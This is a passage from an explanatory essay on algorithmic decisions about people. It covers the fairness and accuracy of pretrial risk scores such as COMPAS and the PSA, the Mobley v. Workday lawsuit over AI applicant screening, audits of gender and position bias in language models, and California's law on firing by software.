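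Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) cites studies in New Jersey and in counties in New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas, all of which found that the scores predict pretrial outcomes. But a score that predicts outcomes may still do so less well than the judge who receives it.

### Selective labels

A court can check its forecasts only for the people it releases. If a judge keeps a man in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The PSA's developers faced this problem at the start. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they assembled 1,515,051 cases but studied only the 746,525 in which the defendant left jail at some point before trial.

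Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 reoffend, and jails the other 20 because of something not in their records, such as a threat against a witness. The observed reoffending rate is 10%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 would have reoffended, to 28%, if all of them would have. A model trained on the released defendants would give all 100 a risk of 10%, and a court that followed it might release 20 people whom the judge had good reason to hold. The data would look the same if the judge had instead jailed 20 harmless people out of prejudice.

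The same problem affects judges' incentives. McKay points out that a judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient. A defendant who commits a crime after release may end up in the news, while nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble if released. This may push judges towards harsher decisions than the public would want if it could see both kinds of mistake.

### The COMPAS dispute

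COMPAS is a commercial risk score made by Northpointe. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica also complained that Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores, so a defendant could not find out what had raised his.

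ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to public criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 classed as "low", and the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, and their counts for Black and white defendants were as follows.

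| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-scored people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the same table correctly, but they relied on different figures from it. ProPublica's accusation concerned two gaps in error rates. The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders who had a higher score, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was much higher for white defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in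 ten of the people who received one went on to reoffend, whatever their race.

Critics found faults in ProPublica's analysis, but correcting them did not remove the gaps in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a mistake in assembling the data had left too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. Others objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending was too strict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried a higher cut-off of 7 and still found large gaps.

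### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova also proved that the gaps follow from the property Northpointe was defending. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends (its *base rate*), $PPV$ the share of flagged people who reoffend (the *positive predictive value*), and $FNR$ and $FPR$ the false negative and false positive rates. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

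To see why, take a group of $N$ people. Of these, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$ of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-PPV)/PPV$ people wrongly. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by $(1-p)N$, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

In a hypothetical example, a risk tool scores two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

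| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable once a flag was equally likely to be correct for both.

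If two groups have different base rates and the same share of flagged people reoffend in each, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates unless the flag is never wrong. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies equally to a judge who has never seen a risk score. A more accurate tool would narrow the gap. If 90% of flagged people reoffended in the example, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3%. The proof therefore doesn't justify COMPAS's error rates, since the tool might have been more accurate. Nor does it show that the base rates are right, since they depend on whom the police arrest.

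In the example, a court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 280 harmless people in the second group instead of 120, which would raise that group's rate to 40%. But then only 39% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first, so a flag would be much weaker evidence against defendants in the second group. The court could instead flag fewer people in the first group, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, some of whose victims would presumably belong to the same group.

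Choosing between these options is a moral question. Equal false positive rates appeal to anyone who considers the harmless defendant's position, because he has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of jail than a harmless defendant of another race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against this standard as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested another 500 people from the first group, all of them harmless and all with low scores, its false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%. The 200 people wrongly flagged would be no better off, and 500 others would have been arrested needlessly.

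The consequences of a high score also matter. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a high score meant 60 extra days in jail, the Broward false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about 13 more days there on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Being wrongly flagged would do little harm if a high score instead meant help with getting to court. A court can therefore reduce the unfairness by changing how it responds to high scores, even if it keeps the same scoring system.

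### A simulated algorithm and real overrides

The COMPAS dispute was about how a tool's mistakes are distributed, and it did not settle whether judges would make fewer. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using court records from New York City. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and simulated the results of letting it choose whom to release. They reported that the model did much better than the judges.

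The researchers got around selective labels by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge with similar cases releases 80. The researchers can let the algorithm pick 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know what all of these people did, because a judge released them. The study became influential, but it simulated an algorithm whose decisions nobody could change, while judges in real courts can override the algorithm.

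Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what judges do with that freedom. According to their 2023 working paper, the data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city developed its own tool, which scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for those who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

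Judges overrode the tool in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in 54% of those where it recommended detention. Its recommendations still influenced them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation changed.

A simple count of new arrests would not show whether the overrides were any good, because a judge who releases more people will tend to see more misconduct whatever her skill. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 85% with the lowest scores. The difference is

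$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people whom judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same number. A judge who disagrees with the tool only about how many people to release gets a difference of zero. If she is worse than the tool at telling who is risky, the difference is positive.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Cases reached judges more or less at random, depending on who was on shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. Without this extrapolation, when they assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed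 defendant, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

With the extended line, the estimate was 90%. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, although that figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The line also implied that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Taken at face value, this means that the people in jail were less risky on average than the people released, but the 14.7% is uncertain enough that the two groups may have been about equally risky, in which case detention would still have achieved very little.

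The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and it was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It therefore seems unlikely that the result arose because the judges were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing only violent crime.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They also tended to be fairer, with smaller differences in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, so their advantage came from choosing which cases to override. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. NBER's *Algorithms,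 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the weaker judges, unlike the better ones, also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, by releasing fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw next.

Letting only the better judges override would be hard to put into practice, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Most biographical facts, including experience, party and gender, did not predict skill, but judges with a background in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Teaching all judges to consider what the better ones consider may be more practical, though the study did not test this.

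### The randomised trial in Dane County

The mid-Atlantic judges all had the tool, so the study cannot show whether it improved their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received the PSA report. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

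The researchers scored each way of deciding by its errors:

$$R = p_{10} + \ell \, p_{01}$$

Here $p_{10}$ is the share of all cases in which a defendant gets a signature bond and is then rearrested, $p_{01}$ is the share in which a defendant who would not have been rearrested has to post cash bail, and $\ell$ is the weight of the second error relative to the first. With $\ell = 1$, both errors count equally.

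Selective labels make $p_{01}$ impossible to observe, but a randomised trial shows how much the PSA changes it. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases with the report and 1,000 without, assigned at random. Both sets then contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those people with the report and 580 without it, the report has spared about 20 people needless bail, whatever the total number who would stay out of trouble.

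The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing the report, but neither kind of error changed significantly. The researchers also looked for cases where the report would be worth giving, and found them only among defendants with fairly high scores and the violence flag. Restricting the report to those defendants would cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

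The trial had no cases that the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results when comparing it with the judge. Within that range, following the PSA's recommendations would have imposed needless cash bail on clearly more people than the judge did. Its rate of missed rearrests did not differ significantly from the judge's. The researchers then gave the same nine factors and other PSA inputs to Llama3, an open-source language model, and found the same pattern. Newer models might do better, but a model given only the PSA's inputs would still lack the judge's other information.

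Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, from about 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of their method. The results also depend on $\ell$, which is how bad needless bail is relative to a missed rearrest. The data clearly favour the judge over the PSA only if $\ell$ is at least 1.78. Below that the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA did not come out clearly ahead at any value they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Chouldechova cites estimates, for reoffending scores in general, that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put $\ell$ below 0.4. Someone who accepts those estimates should regard the Dane County comparison as undecided, but someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person for 83 days is worse than a shoplifting arrest should prefer the judge.

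### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different things, so their results don't contradict each other, even though an algorithm outperformed most judges in one city and did worse than a judge in Wisconsin.

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Tool | The city's own score | PSA, and Llama3 |
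| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Bad outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest, in the main analysis |
| How strict the tool is | Matched to each judge | As strict as its own recommendations |

The last row probably matters most. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants would reoffend. A tool ranks 8 of them among the 15 riskiest defendants and all 10 among the 20 riskiest, but it recommends demanding bail from the top 40. That gives 30 needless bails and no missed reoffenders. The judge demands bail from 15 people and catches 5 of the 10, which gives 10 needless bails and 5 misses. If both errors count equally, the judge does better, with 15 errors to the tool's 30. But if the tool also recommended bail for only 15 people, it would have 7 needless bails and 2 misses, and its 9 errors would be fewer than the judge's 15. The first comparison resembles the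 one in Dane County and the second resembles the one in the mid-Atlantic city, so the same tool could do worse than the judge in one and better in the other.

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the Dane County judge's decisions in most cases where they disagreed. This suggests that the county should review its cut-off before giving up on the scores, though it doesn't prove that the PSA ranks defendants well. A separate formula turns the scores into recommendations, so officials could make the recommendations more lenient without changing the forecasts.

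The judges and their working conditions differed too. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and the prosecutor almost never present. They had little opportunity to learn anything that the tool did not account for. Since 10% of those judges outperformed their algorithm, finding one good judge elsewhere would not be surprising. Predicting the two outcomes also takes different skills, because a defendant who forgets a court date may be very different from one who commits a burglary.

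A court thinking of buying a risk score therefore can't rely on either result. It needs a trial with its own judges and cut-off, and it should decide how bad needless bail is before seeing the results.

### How a recommendation changes a judge's incentives

The discussion so far treats a recommendation as information that a judge uses well or badly, but a recommendation can also protect the judge from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which the recommendation changed while the information stayed the same.

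Before a new state law in June 2011, Kentucky's judges already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, based on a score from 0 to 24. A defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for a past failure to appear, 2 for earlier misdemeanours and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate band. If he also had no verified means of support, he got one more point and became high risk. The new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

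About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risks, but before the law judges had released only 32% of these without money bail. After it, lenient decisions rose by about half for defendants just below the cut-off and did not change for those just above it. Albright's current abstract puts the rise lower, at 30–40%. The law gave judges no new information about any defendant, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about the forecast. Albright attributes the rise to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if a release went wrong. Judges in this position keep all their formal authority, but some of the real authority passes to whoever wrote the recommendation.

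Fear of blame can also make judges more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so the additional detention seems to have prevented very little of it.

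Albright also found that Kentucky's recommendation unintentionally helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. Suppose the recommendation leads judges in one county, with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, to release an extra 20% of each group without money bail. In another county, with 400 white and 600 Black defendants, it leads them to release an extra 5% of each. Across both counties, 15% of white defendants benefit but only 7% of Black defendants, although every judge has treated the two races alike. The racial finding is less secure than the main one because it comes from the 2024 version of the paper and the current abstract does not mention it. If it is right, an audit of the tool alone would miss the gap, because defendants with the same score received the same recommendation.

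## AI screening of job applicants

A recruiter with 400 applications for one job may open only 40 of them, and software often determines which 40. Some of this software filters out applicants who don't meet a condition, such as a minimum score. Other software ranks applicants, listing those it rates highest first. Either way, a recruiter may never read some of the applications, whereas an American bail judge sees every defendant, if only for five minutes by video.

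Ranking applicants can exclude as many people as filtering them, even though it removes nobody from the list. Suppose a recruiter with 400 applications reads from the top of the ranking and stops once she has found eight people to interview. If that takes her 40 applications, she rejects the other 360 on their rank alone when she closes the vacancy, the same result as if the software had filtered out nine in ten.

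A slight bias in the scores also matters more as the shortlist gets shorter. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good and would have the same bell curve of scores, but the software deducts a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) from every score in the second group. A cut-off that passes half of the first group would pass 46% of the second, or 8% fewer, while one that passes 5% of the first group would pass about 4% of the second, or 19% fewer. An auditor who compared only the average scores might dismiss the penalty as trivial.

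The scores may also rest on poor information. A model trained on an employer's past hires learns whom the employer liked, which is not a valid measure of who does the job well. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the lawyer Anthony May gives the example of a firm whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse. Software that looks for similar people will favor applicants who played lacrosse.

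### The claims in Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* describes the case as the first broad challenge to the algorithms behind AI screening. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was turned down less than an hour later.

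The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and shows the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that two companies had built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

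Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining claims rely on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the American law firm Duane Morris, a 2025 executive order stopped the federal employment regulator from using the theory, but private plaintiffs still can.

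Workday first argued that discrimination law applies to employers, and that it only sells software. Judge Lin rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

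Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does so. Because the employers did not intend to discriminate, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law didn't cover the vendor. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from an outside human recruiter, because the legal test is which function an employer has handed over, not how the agent performs it.

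Under this theory, Workday is potentially liable only if its software contributes some judgement beyond applying criteria the employer chose. Otherwise, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

### Workday's reply that employers decide

Workday also maintains that its customers make every hiring decision. In 2025 it told the court that it does not recommend applicants, screen them out or assess how likely they are to succeed. Lin answered in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying someone a recommendation. The software could still be part of the decision even if it could not reject anyone automatically.

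Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, regards Workday's defence that employers make the hiring decisions as a way of shifting blame, because the record shows a human decision even when a busy reviewer had no practical choice but to approve. The argument is strong for recruiters in that position, but some Workday customers never switched on the AI screening features, and the company is right that those employers made the decisions themselves.

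Employers' own records could largely show whether recruiters or the screening software decide who advances. If recruiters advance 20% of applicants graded "strong" and 18% of similar applicants graded "low", the grade has little influence and the employers are making the decisions. If they advance only 1% of those similar applicants graded "low", the software has most of the authority in practice.

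Lin's 2025 order allowed people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications since September 2020. More than 15,000 have joined. At this stage plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations, so the order is not evidence that the software discriminated.

### The ruling of June 2026 and what remains unproved

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of an expanded complaint proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Three more people had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs and added claims under California law. Workday argued that this law did not cover applicants outside the state, but Lin held that it could apply to them because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. She also held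 that Workday is responsible for its own conduct under that law, so the plaintiffs need not first show that its customers are liable.

Another surviving claim concerns proxies, facts that stand in for a trait the software isn't given. The plaintiff Jill Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a new argument that Workday is liable as an employer for using these methods on its own applicants. She dismissed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, and did not decide whether either was true.

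Other rulings have been mixed. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a June decision that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, and a July decision that the company could not appeal the age question early. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot check those tests.

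*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked Lin in September 2026 to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone affected. According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs claim that rejections of Black applicants differ from what one would expect by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15.

Those numbers sound enormous, but they measure how confident one can be that a gap exists, not how large it is. For two groups of $n$ applications each, with rejection rates near 90% that differ by $d$, the number of standard deviations is roughly

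$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / n}}$$

Eighteen standard deviations would mean a gap of 7.6 percentage points with 10,000 applications in each group, but less than one point with a million in each. Chance can't explain either gap, but differences in qualifications or employers' own preferences might.

The timing of rejections is also ambiguous. The plaintiffs argue that many arrive overnight or at weekends, too quickly for a person to have read the application. That suggests automation, but it could be a simple rule written by the employer, such as one that instantly rejects anyone without a work permit. Under Lin's distinction, such a rule would count as a simple tool like a spreadsheet.

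Mobley's long run of rejections also proves little unless we know how similar applicants fared. If an average applicant gets an interview from 3% of applications, about 5% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get none by chance. If the rate is 10%, only about one in 38,000 will.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age group. It argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data contained no ages, and had declined to say what caused the disparities. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

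That last comparison would be strong evidence if it covered rejection rates, but most applications everywhere end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between groups at similar employers with the feature on and off. If Black applicants' rejection rate is 2 points higher than white applicants' with the feature off and 5 points higher with it on, the feature probably accounts for 3 of the 5 points. If the gap is 2 points in both cases, the feature probably isn't the cause.

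Lin will hear both motions in March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Other cases may also end without a court deciding whether the software discriminated. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim before a court has established whether it used AI at all.

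### Testing neutrality by changing one feature

A researcher with access to a system can test it without waiting for a lawsuit. She can submit the same application twice, changing only one irrelevant feature, such as the first name, and see whether the result changes. Social scientists have long tested employers this way, by answering real job advertisements with invented applications. The method is even better suited to software, because researchers can submit 1,000 nearly identical applications without raising suspicion.

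Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 large language models to choose between two people based on short profiles. Being chosen meant either a benefit, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage, or a harm, such as a layoff, an eviction or blame for a failed project. To isolate the effect of gender, Rozado swapped the gender labels and names between the two profiles and asked again.

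When being chosen was good for the candidate, most models picked women slightly more often than men. Removing the line that stated the candidate's gender reduced the gap but did not close it, probably because the names still indicated gender. When being chosen was bad for the candidate, as in a layoff, the models picked men and women about equally often. If the models simply rated women more highly, they should have laid off fewer women than men, so the preference seems to depend partly on how the question is asked.

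Ethnicity made less difference. Most models showed no statistically significant preference in the favourable scenarios. Pooling all their decisions revealed a deviation that Rozado calls extremely small, and it disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field. Selection rates were similar across ethnic groups in the unfavourable scenarios.

An earlier experiment, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gives a better idea of how large a gender preference can be. It covered 22 models and 70 professions, with two CVs at a time, and in 30,800 choices the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. The researchers presented every pair twice with the names reversed, so a model that ignored the names would have scored 50%. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which the woman won both times, and $m$ the share in which the man did, then

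$$\text{share of women chosen} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - m}{2}$$

A share of 56.9% makes $w - m$ equal to 13.8%, so in at least 13.8% of pairs the model chose the woman whichever CV had her name on it. Rozado reports that this preference was not apparent when the models assessed one CV at a time. An employer might therefore avoid much of the problem by having the model assess each CV separately.

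Other audits have had partly different results. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, researchers who changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts found that models rated both women and people of colour above white men. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) found a similar pattern in Claude 2.0, which also disfavoured older people. The effects of race and gender were smaller when only names indicated them. These experiments used different models, instructions and ways of signalling identity, so an employer can't assume that a result for one system holds for another, or even for the next version of the same system.

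The audits mostly found preferences for the groups that the Workday plaintiffs say the software harms. But they tested general-purpose language models, not Workday's features. Their swap tests also detect only whether a name or label changes the result when everything else stays the same, whereas real applicants differ in other ways too.

Suppose a model deducts ten points for any year-long gap in an applicant's work history. It passes a test that swaps the names on CVs, because changing the name doesn't change the score. But people who have been seriously ill are more likely to have such a gap, so the model will reject them more often. Hughes alleges this kind of harm. To find it, an employer has to compare real outcomes across groups and then ask whether a gap in work history is relevant to the job.

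Rozado therefore recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model while monitoring results by group. An employer can do both only if it stores those details outside the model. The Workday data, for example, lacks applicants' ages, so nobody can measure an age gap without obtaining or estimating them.

### Testing whether the order of candidates matters

In Rozado's favourable scenarios, most models tended to prefer the candidate who came first in the prompt, the text given to the model. He describes the effect of order as marked and the effects of gender and ethnicity as slight. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also found that position mostly mattered more than gender, and that models preferred certain names. But in its tests the preference could shift from the first candidate to the last depending on the candidates' quality, so an employer can't correct for it by assuming that first place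 always helps.

Anyone can check whether the order of candidates affects a system's choice by showing it 100 pairs, each in both orders, and counting how often the chosen person changes. The results might be as follows.

| What the model does | Pairs | Wins for the first-listed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same person in both orders | 70 | 70 |
| Picks whoever comes first, both times | 24 | 48 |
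| Picks whoever comes second, both times | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 118 of 200 |

The model chooses a different person in 30 pairs when the candidates' order is reversed, so it decided those pairs on position rather than merit. The first-listed candidate wins 118 of 200 choices, or 59%, but this figure understates the problem. If the model had favored the first place in 15 of the 30 pairs and the second place in the other 15, the first-listed candidate would have won exactly half the time, and the model would have appeared unbiased while still deciding 30 pairs by order.

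Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the tester should repeat each order several times before attributing all 30 changes to position. If ten choices change even when the order stays the same, some of the 30 may be random. How close the candidates were also matters. When two are equally good, something has to break the tie, but if one is clearly better and loses because she was listed second, the employer has lost a good applicant.

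An AI system that prefers the first applicant on a list can produce group bias, even though it might break no discrimination law because list position is not a protected trait. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically, people whose surnames begin with A gain an advantage, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

When a model compares two applicants, the employer can run the comparison in both orders and send a recruiter any case where the choice changes, though this doubles the computing required. Longer lists are harder to check. *Fragile Preferences* found that models choosing among three people tended to prefer the middle one, who stays in the middle when the list is reversed, so the tester would have to rotate all three candidates through each position. Scoring applicants one at a time removes the effect of their order within the prompt, but the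 scores may still have other flaws.

### Human recruiters and AI interviewers

Human recruiters fail the same neutrality tests. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues' 2017 review of American field experiments found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants. In the CV experiment above, the models chose women 32% more often than men. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a forced choice between two similar people can turn a slight preference into a decision. Still, an employer that rejects software for its bias may return to recruiters with a larger bias or an opposite one.

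A fair comparison would also measure who chooses better employees, which is difficult because employers know only how the people they hired turned out. This selective labels problem, which also arises in bail decisions, can make a useful score appear to have no value.

Suppose 60% of high-scoring applicants would do well in a job, but only 30% of low-scoring ones. A recruiter hires 50 high scorers, of whom 30 do well. She also hires 10 low scorers who impressed her in person, and 6 of them do well. The success rate is 60% in both groups because the low scorers she hired were exceptional. The company has no performance records for the other low scorers, so an analyst using only its records could wrongly conclude that the score doesn't predict performance.

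In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days.

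These percentages are shares of all applicants, so they do not depend on comparing only the people hired. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants start work after a human interview and 80 are still there a month later. With AI interviews, 118 would start and about 94 would stay. Roughly 80% of starters stay in both cases, so the AI interviews seem to have helped the company find more suitable people, rather than people who stayed longer.

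This is good evidence for letting AI conduct interviews for jobs of this kind, but weaker evidence for letting it choose whom to hire, because recruiters made that decision and staying for a month is a modest measure of success. The company also never learned how the applicants it rejected would have performed. To find out, it would have to hire some applicants at random, or at least some it would normally reject, and few employers want to pay for that.

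### California's law on firing by software

The central rule of California's No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to fire or discipline people who already work for them, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 30, 2026, as CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

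The law's second rule requires a human to review and corroborate the decision when an employer relies primarily but not solely on a system, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Workers have a right to know that their employer used AI, and can ask to see the data behind the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that these duties add to existing regulations.

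How much the law protects anyone will depend on what counts as corroboration. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her output fell by a third. Her manager adds nothing by looking up the same figure and agreeing, but would be checking the decision if he found that her scanner had been broken for two weeks. The packer's right to see the data gives her a chance to point out the broken scanner herself.

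The law does not give job applicants these protections. An earlier version would have covered hiring and promotion too, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to broad restrictions and to requiring notification for even "the most innocuous tools". That objection to notification is reasonable for tasks as simple as sorting a spreadsheet, but applicants are less likely than employees to notice a wrong decision, because they seldom know what software an employer used or whether anyone read their application.

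## AI in Swedish breast-cancer screening

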